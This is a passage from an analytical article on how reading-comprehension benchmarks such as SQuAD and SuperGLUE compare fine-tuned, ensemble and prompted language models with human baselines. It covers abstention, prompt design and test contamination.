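This only works if neither team has trained its system on the development questions. Miller and colleagues name three SQuAD 1.1 submissions that were trained on them: two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123, and XLNET-123++. This doesn't seem to have helped much on the hidden test, where XLNET-123++ has 20 more exact matches than XLNET-123, out of 9,533 questions, and a slightly lower F1. Card and colleagues left out one SQuAD 2.0 submission because its EM was more than 20 points higher on the development set than on the test set, which made them suspect it had been trained on the development set.

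These margins account only for the choice of questions. A system's score also changes if its developers retrain it from another random seed. Card and colleagues found too little published information to measure that effect.

### When systems passed the human row

The date on which systems first beat people depends on the version of SQuAD, the metric and whether ensembles count. These are the first entries above the human row in the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, with the dates it gives:

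| Benchmark and metric | Human row | First ensemble | First single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, EM | 82.304 | r-net+, Microsoft, 3 January 2018 (82.650) | MARS, Yuanfudao, by 9 May 2018 (82.587) |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.221 | nlnet, Microsoft, 26 September 2018 (91.677) | BERT, Google, 5 October 2018 (91.835) |
| SQuAD 2.0, EM | 86.831 | BERT + DAE + AoA, HIT and iFLYTEK, 20 March 2019 (87.147) | UPM, anonymous, 26 July 2019 (87.193) |
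| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.452 | BERT + DAE + AoA, HIT and iFLYTEK, 20 March 2019 (89.474) | RoBERTa, Facebook, 20 July 2019 (89.795) |

In mid-January 2018, Alibaba announced that its ensemble, SLQA+, had scored 82.440 EM on SQuAD 1.1. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, a post on the company's news site, Alizila, quotes Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, on the milestone where "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Microsoft made a more careful claim on 16 January, announcing an AI that answers questions about a document as well as a person does.

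Alibaba and Microsoft both claimed to be first. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story published by Fortune, reports Alibaba's statement that Microsoft's result became final a day after Alibaba's. Microsoft later described its R-NET system as the first to reach parity with people. The leaderboard lists Microsoft's entry under 3 January and Alibaba's under 5 January, which are probably the submission dates.

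The Bloomberg story also reports that Alibaba's model answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, and the hidden test has only 9,533. On that test, Alibaba's ensemble had 13 more exact matches than the human baseline, and Microsoft's had 33 more. If a system and the crowdworkers had different results on just 5 per cent of the questions, a lead would need to be about 43 questions to be statistically significant. The companies' single models were behind the human baseline, Alibaba's by 178 questions and Microsoft's by 229.

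Even the ensembles scored more than 2.5 F1 points below the human baseline. On answers that missed an exact match, Alibaba's ensemble averaged an F1 of about 0.35, compared with 0.50 for people. Its misses must therefore have included more wrong answers, while people's misses more often had just an extra or missing word.

Some of SQuAD's own creators objected to the headlines. In a January 2018 article from The Verge, reposted on downes.ca, Percy Liang says that even elementary school reading tests are harder, because they ask why someone did something or what would have happened otherwise. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University told The Verge that researchers had measured human performance to check the quality of the dataset, not to find out how well people read. But Pranav Rajpurkar thought the result was meaningful because, he said, nobody before SQuAD could have been certain that computers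 would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia.

*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, concluded that they were not. It gives an example of how a vague question lowers the human score. When asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". More careful publications also made errors about the human test. Stanford HAI wrote in 2021 that the people had answered multiple-choice questions, although they had marked spans of text.

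Microsoft's nlnet came within 0.02 points of the human F1 on 9 September 2018, and a new version passed it 17 days later. BERT's single model also passed it the following month.

On SQuAD 2.0, the first ensemble to beat the human baseline came from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK. It led by 0.022 points of F1, the credit for about two questions, and by 28 exact matches. The same system as a single model scored 88.621 F1 and was below the human baseline on both metrics. Four months later, RoBERTa became the first single model to pass the human F1, but it had one fewer exact match than the baseline (7,694 against 7,695).

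People and systems probably share fewer errors than two systems do, so a system needs a larger lead over the human baseline than over another system for it to be significant. If the errors of people and systems were independent, the lead would have to be about 90 questions. In September 2019, ALBERT became the first single model to exceed that, with 113 more exact matches than the human baseline.

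### The same question on SuperGLUE

On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, averaging over tasks can also decide a close result. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters became the first single model to pass the human average in December 2020, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. In January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models topped the leaderboard with 90.3. The overall score is the average of eight tasks, and for tasks with two metrics SuperGLUE uses the mean of the two.

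| Task | People | DeBERTa, single model | DeBERTa, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions on a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| CB: whether a writer is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 96.1 | 96.7 |
| COPA: which of two causes or effects is likelier | 100.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC: questions with several possible right answers | 66.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD: filling a gap in a statement about a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
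| RTE: whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 91.9 | 92.3 |

People scored higher than both the single DeBERTa model and the ensemble on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's lead in the average depends on MultiRC, where people scored unusually low. Without it, people lead the single model by 1.2 points and the ensemble by 0.7. Stanford HAI pointed out at the time that passing the human average did not mean passing people on every task.

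The ensemble's scores differ from the single model's on only three tasks, CB, COPA and WiC, and people still score higher on all three. Small gains on these tasks widened the lead over people in the average score from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

### What an ensemble score is good for

An ensemble's score estimates how well existing models can do on a test when the amount of computation hardly matters. The ensemble is also a real system that someone could use, but every member has to process every question. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters, so an ensemble of seven has about 2.4 billion and needs seven times the computation. The extra computation might not be worth a gain of 1.3 F1 points for a search engine that answers millions of questions a day, but it might be for a law firm that wants the most accurate reading of a few contracts.

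A fair comparison of small and large systems counts the parameters of every model in an ensemble. A seven-member BERT ensemble, for example, is larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa, even though each member is small.

The nearest equivalent for today's general models is to sample many answers from one model and then choose among them, either by a vote or with a second model that scores each attempt. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported both kinds of score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems:

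| Model | Standard score | Score with several attempts and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |

For the higher scores, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick one of the rest. Sonnet 4's failures fell by more than a quarter, a larger reduction than for any ensemble in the SQuAD table. Part of the reason is probably that a program can be run and checked, whereas a SQuAD answer has no such test and has to be chosen by a vote or a verifier. Repeated samples from one model may share more errors than separately trained models do.

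Some benchmarks report the share of questions on which at least one of several attempts is correct. This is a different measure, because picking the successful attempt requires knowing the right answer, which a user doesn't know.

In Sekharan and colleagues' test on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.45 EM points. Several SQuAD ensembles beat their single models by more than that, so sampling Claude repeatedly, but not Gemini, could plausibly reverse the order. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B leads Gemini by 4.3 points, which is more than any ensemble in the SQuAD table gained except BiDAF's.

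## What fine-tuning supplies that a zero-shot prompt does not

Llama 3 8B leads because it was fine-tuned on SQuAD's training questions. When Sekharan and colleagues gave the untuned model the same 10,000 development questions with only an instruction, it scored 56.9 EM, about 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After one pass over 87,000 training questions, it scored 90.9. They ran the same before-and-after test on two larger open models. The last two columns show each model's gain separately for questions with and without an answer.

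| Model | EM before | EM after | Gain from answerable questions | Gain from unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 90.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.3 | 87.5 | 4.3 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.4 | 94.2 | 11.1 | 11.8 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 51 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and afterwards 12 per cent. Gemini and Claude, with only a prompt, answered 11 and 9 per cent. Fine-tuning brought the small model roughly level with the large commercial models on abstaining and took it past them on answerable questions, which account for its whole lead over Gemini. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a lead on answerable questions, since the fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b matched a reference on only 81 per cent of them, against Gemini's 85. It beat Gemini overall because it abstained more reliably.

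### What a model learns from 130,319 questions

SQuAD 2.0's training set has 86,821 questions with a marked answer and 43,498 without one. A fine-tuned model learns from the marked answers where crowdworkers tend to start and stop. Sekharan and colleagues give the example of a passage that describes an instance of the travelling salesman problem, a round trip of at most 10 km through all sites in Milan. One reference answer is "round trip through all sites in Milan", another starts earlier, at "asking for", and a third ends later, with the 10 km limit. An instruction to give the shortest exact quotation doesn't settle whether the distance limit is part of the answer.

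Claude's misses show the effect of not having seen such examples. On 888 answerable questions, its answer matched no reference. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, judge each of these answers against the passage and, separately, against the references. It rated 95 per cent as complete and supported by the passage, but only 35 per cent as equivalent to a reference. In the comparison with the references, it most often found that the answer overlapped with the reference but left out or added something important. An LLM judge can be too lenient, but the gap between the two figures suggests that Claude usually found the right part of the passage but started or ended its answer at a different point from the references.

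The training set also shows a model what SQuAD's unanswerable questions look like. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of them, from the development set, by how they differ from the passage:

| How the question departs from the passage | Share |
|---|---|
| It asks for something that the passage simply doesn't state | 24% |
| It swaps a name, number or date for another | 21% |
| It uses an antonym | 20% |
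| It uses a word that rules out what the passage states | 15% |
| It adds or removes a negation | 9% |
| It sets a condition that nothing in the passage meets | 4% |
| It does have an answer, so the label is wrong | 7% |

One swapped question is about a body's Fourth Assessment Report, but the passage gives a sea-level projection from the Third. If the training set has the same mix, a fine-tuned model is trained on about 9,000 such questions. It can learn from them how the workers altered questions and how strictly to read a question.

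Some of that strictness may be agreement with wrong labels. Claude answered 426 questions labelled unanswerable, and the judge accepted 385 of those answers as supported by the passage. That is 7.7 per cent of all the unanswerable questions in the test, and the figure for Gemini is 10.3 per cent. Both are near the 7 per cent that Rajpurkar and colleagues judged to be mislabelled in a sample of 100. The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B answered only 5.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions. If 7 per cent of them really have an answer, a perfect reader would score 93 on this half of the test, and the fine-tuned model's 94.6 would be too high. The sample is too small to establish this, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole difference to better comprehension.

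A fine-tuned encoder also has the advantage that it can only select words from the passage. Developers can partly reproduce this in a prompted model through its output settings. Sekharan and colleagues made every model reply in a fixed format with one field for the question's identifier and one for the answer, which keeps out stray sentences but doesn't force the answer to be a quotation from the passage.

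### How the no-answer threshold works

Developers need labelled questions to set a fine-tuned model's no-answer threshold, the probability above which it abstains. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, against half of the development questions, so a model that has learned the training mix will expect too many answers. The correction for a changed mix is

new odds = old odds × (odds in the test mix / odds in the training mix)

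where the odds are the number of unanswerable questions for each answerable one. They are 43,498 / 86,821, or 0.50, in the training set and 5,945 / 5,928, or 1.00, in the development set, so the odds of "no answer" should double. Suppose a well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often it is right, gives a question a one-third chance of having no answer. The odds are 0.5, which double to 1, so on the development set the question is a toss-up. Such a model should abstain at about one third, or a little lower because even a correct answer may not match the reference wording.

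Real models are not this well calibrated. In a 2024 study, the thresholds that gave three fine-tuned models their highest F1 were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.86, all well above a third. The threshold therefore corrects for each model's scale as well as for the mix of questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that tuning the threshold on the development set did slightly better than taking the model's most likely output, and suggested the change in the mix as a possible reason.

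A prompted model usually gives an answer or an abstention with no probability attached. To change how often it abstains, its developers have to reword the prompt, and they can't predict how much a new wording will change the rate.

### A widely applicable headline and its parts

Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared three small fine-tuned models with six general models on all 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 development questions, and concluded that small fine-tuned models beat the leading general ones on this benchmark. They published the full output of the scoring script, so their totals can be broken down.

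| Model | Parameters | F1, all | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | EM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 124 million | 82.4 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 73.7 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 57.1 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 67 million | 70.2 | 68.1 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 223 million | 66.0 | 72.4 | 59.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not published | 59.6 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
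| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 52.7 | 74.2 | 31.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 50.1 | 59.4 | 40.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 47.2 | 80.8 | 13.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 28.3 | 55.3 | 1.3 | 21.0 |

RoBERTa leads Llama 3.1 8B by 35.2 points, and 34.9 of them come from unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, the two models are nearly level. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were answers to questions it should have declined, so the total scores alone understate how well it reads.

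The near tie on answerable questions flatters Llama a little, however. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, point out that this score is a product:

F1 on answerable questions = share of them answered × average F1 of those answers

A model that hardly ever abstains answers nearly every answerable question, so its first factor is close to 1. RoBERTa abstains on most unanswerable questions and must sometimes abstain on answerable ones too. If it declined one answerable question in ten, its F1 would average about 90 on the ones it answered, rather than the 81 it averages across all answerable questions. Fischer and colleagues don't report how often RoBERTa abstained on answerable questions.

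Llama 3.1 70B has the opposite profile. It abstained almost as reliably as RoBERTa but scored 15 points lower than the 8B model on answerable questions, which is odd for a larger model from the same family. It matched a reference exactly on only 33 per cent of these questions, but its misses averaged an F1 of 0.49, so most contained part of the right answer. Fischer and colleagues counted how many single-character changes would turn each answer into a reference. The 70B model's EM rose sharply once they allowed eight to ten changes, which suggests that many of its answers had the same few extra characters. They had seen Llama models end their answers with a nine-character bracketed label, and the clean-up may have missed some of these labels.

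If the 70B model had matched the 8B model on answerable questions and kept its own score on unanswerable ones, its total would have been 81.2, about a point behind RoBERTa. A model that abstains more probably couldn't quite match the 8B model on answerable questions, so 81.2 is an upper estimate of what the 70B model could have scored with better formatting.

GPT-4 Turbo's EM of 46.5 is lower than the 50.1 of a program that always abstains. Much of this also seems to come from the form of its replies. The reference for an unanswerable question is an empty string, so the number of character changes equals the length of the reply. Replies counted as wrong on these questions averaged about 17 characters for the three fine-tuned models and about 64, or roughly ten words, for GPT-4 Turbo. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's replies may have been wrong answers in full sentences, and others may have been explanations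 of why the passage has no answer. Fischer and colleagues saw such explanations from the Llama models, and the script counts them as wrong unless the clean-up catches them.

### What the general models received

Fischer and colleagues' prompt for the general models contains a worked example, which makes the test few-shot rather than zero-shot, although they describe the models as working out of the box. The example gives a passage about Beyoncé's childhood, asks which religion she grew up in, and answers "Methodist". It shows the model how short an answer should be, but not how to abstain, because the answer is in the passage. For abstaining, the prompt has only an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the model can't find the answer in the text.

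The prompt also tells the model to think step by step: decide whether the question is answerable, find the answer and quote it exactly. But it then asks for only the shortest possible quotation. A model that writes out its reasoning loses points under string matching.

Another setting may have worked against the general models. Fischer and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared, to encourage brief answers close to the text. In common implementations the penalty also covers words in the prompt, so it would make the model less likely to copy from the passage, even though the test rewards copying.

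Fischer and colleagues used text patterns to remove polite phrases and stray markers from the Llama models' answers. They judged that GPT-4 Turbo followed the instructions closely enough not to need this. To be fair to the fine-tuned models, they also avoided heavier clean-up tailored to each model. But GPT-4 Turbo's answers were the furthest from the references, needing 28.6 character changes on average, against 21.6 for the next furthest, Llama 3.2 1B, so GPT-4 Turbo might have gained from the same clean-up.

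Fischer and colleagues set the fine-tuned models' no-answer threshold using the same questions on which they scored the models, taking the mean of the thresholds that gave the best EM and the best F1. This gave the models only a small advantage, because fitting a single number to 11,873 questions leaves little room for overfitting. Even the best threshold would have given RoBERTa an F1 of 82.47, against the 82.43 they report. Having an adjustable threshold at all mattered more than tuning it on the test questions.

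Most of these choices probably lowered the general models' scores, but the worked example raised them. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt may exist. Their second experiment also limits the headline result. Llama 3.1 70B beat all three fine-tuned models on three of five other datasets, when each model was given 1,000 questions per dataset and no further training.

### Asking only whether the passage has an answer

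In a study with nearly the opposite result, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, used SQuAD 2.0 as a yes/no test. The system reads the passage and the question and decides whether the passage supports an answer. It doesn't have to give one. They wanted a cheap filter that could stop a question before an expensive model tried to answer it. These are some of their accuracy scores:

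| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.5 | |
| Claude 3.5 V2 | 92.5 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.9 | 91.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | | 90.2 |
| ModernBERT-base | | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2 | 56.8 |

On yes/no questions, GPT-4o beats the best fine-tuned encoder by 5.3 points without having seen a training question. The yes/no format removes most of the advantage that fine-tuning gives in the ordinary test, because a model doesn't have to guess where the answer begins and ends, and it can't lose points for wording if it replies "yes" or "no".

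The change of format can't explain the whole reversal, because the studies also differ in other ways. GPT-4o is a later model than GPT-4 Turbo. Abbes and colleagues tried 20 wordings of the question on the general models and found that wording mattered most for the smaller ones, whereas Fischer and colleagues used a single prompt for GPT-4 Turbo. Abbes and colleagues also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings for the encoders, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their best encoder has 355 million parameters, almost three times as many as Fischer's RoBERTa.

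Llama 3.1 8B is the most useful comparison because it appears in both studies. With Fischer's prompt, it abstained on 13.7 per cent of unanswerable questions. With Abbes's, it was right on 81.9 per cent of all questions. If Abbes and colleagues used the ordinary development set, half of which is unanswerable, the model must have abstained on at least 64 per cent of the unanswerable questions, even if it got every answerable question right. It could therefore often detect that an answer was missing, but it rarely abstained when Fischer's prompt asked for an answer.

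The encoders in Abbes's table are not the strongest available either. In the ordinary SQuAD 2.0 test, a system scores 0 on a question if it wrongly decides whether to answer, and at most 1 otherwise, so its F1 can't exceed its accuracy on that decision. Fischer's RoBERTa scored 82.4 F1, so it decided correctly on at least 82.4 per cent of questions, more than the 75.8 that Abbes and colleagues report for a RoBERTa of the same size. The best single model on Stanford's leaderboard scored 92.5 F1, so it decided correctly at least that often, though on different questions. GPT-4o's lead over RoBERTa-large therefore doesn't establish a lead over the best fine-tuned encoders.

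Sekharan and colleagues counted how often each untuned model wrongly abstained, so the same yes/no scoring can be applied to newer models. For the fine-tuned models, they report only the total number of missed answers, some of which were abstentions, so the table gives a range.

| Model | Correct decisions on whether to answer, out of 10,000 | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 9,424 to 9,730 | 94.2 |
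| Claude Opus 4.6, zero-shot | 9,409 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 9,094 to 9,403 | 90.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 9,265 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untuned | 8,433 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 7,335 | 56.9 |

The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B beat Claude by 5.7 points of exact match (EM), although Claude decided correctly whether to answer at least as often. Llama's entire lead comes from matching the reference answers more often on questions that both models tried to answer. The fine-tuned 70B model beat Claude at both deciding and matching, so training on SQuAD still improved the decision for a larger model.

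### What worked examples can replace

A few examples in the prompt can supply some of what fine-tuning does. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 59.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 with no examples, 65.4 with one and 69.8 with several. The last score is slightly higher than that of the best system Rajpurkar and colleagues tested when they introduced SQuAD 2.0, but the paper's table also lists a fine-tuned score of 93.0, which matches the leaderboard F1 of SA-Net on Albert, an ensemble that Stanford tested on the hidden questions.

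A single example made a greater difference for early chat models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports that one example raised gpt-3.5-turbo's scores on SQuAD 1.1 from about 55 to 80 F1 and from about 28 to 62 EM. Three examples gave almost the same average F1 as one. F1 also varied less as examples were added, by ±10.1 points with none, ±2.4 with one and ±0.6 with three. The large gain from the first example and the tiny gain from two more suggest that the model mostly needed to see what an answer should look like.

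Sinha and McDonald tested the effect on 13 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used RadQA, which has the same format as SQuAD 2.0 but asks about radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the doctor's referral without seeing the report, so a quarter of the 614 test questions have no answer because the report doesn't mention what they ask about. The models received no examples, then one answerable example, then two, and finally two answerable examples and an unanswerable one.

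| Examples in the prompt | Average F1 of the 13 models |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2 |
| One answerable | 69.8 |
| Two answerable | 70.6 |
| Two answerable and one unanswerable | 69.3 |

Examples changed the average by at most 1.4 points, so these models already knew from the instruction roughly what form an answer should take.

The unanswerable example lowered F1 in 12 of the 13 models. Sinha and McDonald divided each change in F1 between questions that a model answered both times and questions on which its decision changed. The first part, which measures how well the model picks spans, did not change, so the whole loss came from decisions about whether to answer. The example led the models to decline a total of 272 answerable questions that they had answered before, and three quarters of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 0.5. It also reduced false answers by 55, with LLaMA 4 Scout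 accounting for 34 of that reduction.

The unanswerable example made models more cautious in general but not noticeably better at telling which answers to withhold. Sinha and McDonald tried only one such example, a near miss about gallstones, and a different one might do better. Fischer's prompt had no unanswerable example, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 86 per cent of the unanswerable questions in that test. Adding one might have made the model abstain more often, but on RadQA the gallstones example cut the average share of unanswerable questions that models answered only from 17.1 to 14.3 per cent.

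No number of examples closed the gap in exact wording. RadQA-DPO, a three-billion-parameter system that other researchers had fine-tuned on RadQA, scored 77.5 F1 and 55.2 EM. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 general models without examples, scored 74.8 F1 and 48.2 EM. BERT-MIMIC, an older fine-tuned encoder, scored only 63.6 F1, lower than 12 of the 13 general models, but its 49.4 EM was higher than any of theirs. The comparison is a little loose because the fine-tuned scores come from other papers. Sinha and McDonald also credited the best span when a general model gave more than one, though that should have helped the general models. They suggest that models learn exact span boundaries from training on marked spans, but not from a few examples.

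### Prompts that contain earlier questions

Some developers give the model earlier questions about the same passage, with their answers, before the question it has to answer. OpenAI did this in its GPT-3 prompts for SQuAD 2.0, and Fischer and colleagues report that Meta did too when it evaluated Llama 3. Fischer and colleagues chose not to, because a fine-tuned model is given one question at a time and they thought it unfair to give only the general models the extra questions and answers.

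Earlier questions on the same passage can show the model how long an answer should be and the habits of the people who wrote the questions. A new question is less likely to have the same answer as an earlier one, so the model can discount answers already given. If an earlier question is unanswerable, the model also sees an example of abstaining.

Meta's scores in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) are much higher than Fischer's. The 8B model scored 77.0, and the 70B and 405B models both scored 81.8. These are probably EM scores, since the paper's margins of error fit an all-or-nothing score on 11,873 questions. Fischer measured an EM of 41.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, the next release, and Sekharan and colleagues measured 56.9 for the untuned Llama 3 8B. Some of this spread arises because Meta tested models before training them to follow instructions, whereas the others tested chat versions. But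 the 36-point difference between Meta's 8B score and Fischer's is as large as RoBERTa's lead over Llama 3.1 8B in Fischer's study, even though the two Llama models are closely related. A SQuAD score for Llama is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the prompt was built.

The next table lists general models' scores on SQuAD 2.0 by year and type of prompt. The prompts changed along with the models, so the scores don't measure progress in the models alone.

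| Year | Model | Prompt | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Instruction only | | 59.5 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Several examples | | 69.8 |
| 2023 | ChatGPT | Not stated | 18.1 | 56 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Earlier questions on the passage | 81.8 (probably EM) | |
| 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | One example | 46.5 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | One example | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Optimised instruction | 71.4 | |
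| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Optimised instruction | 85.2 | |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Optimised instruction | 86.7 | |

The ChatGPT row comes from a 2023 test by Bahak and colleagues, whose scores Sekharan and colleagues quote. Its EM and F1 scores are inconsistent under SQuAD's formula. EM and F1 can differ only on answerable questions, which are half the set, so a gap of 38 points overall would require a gap of about 76 points on those questions. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, the gap in the same test was only 23 points (44.4 EM and 67 F1). Bahak and colleagues probably calculated F1 differently on the two versions. Declerck and colleagues cite another 2023 test in which ChatGPT was about 20 per cent behind the best fine-tuned systems on SQuAD 2.0.

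The 2026 scores are the most recent for large commercial models, but Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, which Sinha and McDonald tested only on RadQA. Sekharan and colleagues call their condition zero-shot, but they chose its prompt by comparing three written by people, one improved with an OpenAI tool and others produced by two automatic optimisers. They kept the one that scored best, at 69.6 EM, in a pilot test against SQuAD's reference answers. The model saw no worked examples, but labelled questions helped to choose its instruction. This is a weaker form of the help a fine-tuned model gets from labelled data, and a user who types a question into a chatbot doesn't get it.

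### Public questions and hidden ones

The official leaderboard scores systems on Stanford's hidden questions, while researchers test general models on the development set, whose questions and answers have been on the internet since 2018. The training data of a general model trained on a large share of the internet may include them.

OpenAI checked whether GPT-3's training data contained benchmark test data. Its search flagged more than 90 per cent of SQuAD 2.0's questions as possibly contaminated, because some of their text also occurred in the training data. In a sample of the matches, the researchers found that the training data contained the Wikipedia passages but not the questions and answers. A model trained on a passage may have learned more about its subject, but it can't recall which words a crowdworker marked as the answer.

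Meta used a finer test on Llama 3, counting a question as contaminated if a large enough share of its text belonged to runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in the training data. It then compared the model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean part. The estimated gain from contamination was 26 to 41 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but 0.0 on SQuAD for all three sizes of Llama 3. With looser settings, the test flagged many SQuAD questions but still showed no gain. Meta's researchers suggest that either having seen the text doesn't help on SQuAD or the method needs longer matches to give a good estimate. The result covers only Llama 3, and the developers of Claude and Gemini would have to run such a test themselves, since outsiders can't search their training data.

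Systems also tend to score slightly higher on the development set. The three that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 0.6, 1.7 and 2.6 EM points higher on it than on the hidden set, while people scored 0.6 points lower. The systems' thresholds came from the development set, which probably explains part of the difference.

Sekharan and colleagues claim that their fine-tuned models surpass the best earlier EM on SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3 8B scored 90.94, level with the 90.939 of IE-Net, the ensemble at the top of the leaderboard. But Llama was tested on public questions and IE-Net on hidden ones, and Llama would fall behind if it scored a point or two lower on the hidden questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.24, which is 3.3 points higher than IE-Net. That gap is larger than any of the 2018 differences, so the 70B model may well be the stronger system. Sekharan and colleagues kept the development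 questions out of their fine-tuning data, but they couldn't control what Meta had included when it first trained the models.

Leaked answers would raise the scores of general models and of systems built on them, so contamination can't explain why RoBERTa beat GPT-4 Turbo in Fischer's study. It could explain part of the rise in prompted models' scores since then. RadQA offers a partial check. Its reports come from real hospital records and its licence forbids redistributing them, so the questions are less likely to be in a model's training data. Sinha and McDonald didn't test for leaks, but on RadQA the best prompted model still trailed the best fine-tuned one by 2.7 points of F1 and 7 points of EM.

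## How the choice of test data and of rival model decides the winner

The small models that beat larger ones on SQuAD 2.0 were trained on questions that crowdworkers wrote about the same encyclopaedia and under the same instructions as the test questions. Comparisons on other tasks show how much a tuned model's lead depends on this match between training and test data, and on the general model it is compared with.

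### When the test repeats the training data

*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this match. Its benchmark has 5,760 questions of one kind, such as where the lake is if you are walking south along its east shore (west). Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, got 4.4 per cent right with only an instruction and 100 per cent after fine-tuning on a random 78 per cent of the questions.

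A program generated the questions by filling in six sentence templates with one of eight directions of travel, one of two shores or sides, one of ten ways of moving and one of six subjects, such as "I am" or "She is". The way of moving and the subject don't affect the answer, so the benchmark contains only 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 different problems, each in 60 wordings. A random 78 per cent of the questions almost certainly includes every problem many times. A program that looked up the answers in a table of 96 entries would also score 100 per cent.

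Andreakis and colleagues then withheld particular kinds of question from training and tested the model on those:

| What they withheld from training | Accuracy on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| Some ways of moving, such as "unicycling" | 100.0 |
| One of the six templates | 100.0 |
| Every question with one particular answer, such as north | 93.9 |
| Five of the six templates | 58.7 |
| Every question that mentions north-east or south-west | 33.3 |

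In the fourth test, the model trained only on the lake template. It scored 0 on both templates about islands, where the sea is on the other side of the shore, because it applied the lake rule and gave the opposite direction. The model and the benchmark were the same throughout, so the model's score depended on which questions the researchers held back.

Andreakis and colleagues later reached 100 per cent on all 5,760 questions with a training set that avoided the benchmark's own verbs and subjects. This is a harder test, but they used the benchmark to find the gaps in that training set. When one version scored 0 on the template about a bandstand in a park, they added paraphrases of that template, and when the next version made five mistakes on the template about a road, they did the same. The final score shows that the training data covers this benchmark completely, and they conclude that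 the model matches sentence patterns and has no map of the space.

### Tuned models against GPT-5.4 and Claude

Most benchmarks are more varied than this one, and tuned models still lead on some of them by a wide margin. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction, in which a system reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them from a fixed list, for example that a person attended a school. They fine-tuned five open models, with 360 million to three billion parameters, on up to 200,000 examples. For the general comparison, they pooled the training data of seven benchmarks and tested the models on each benchmark's own test set.

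OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the list of allowed labels but no worked examples. The F1 score counts whole relations instead of words, so a label is either right or wrong. Pairs of names with no relation affect the score only if a model wrongly gives them one.

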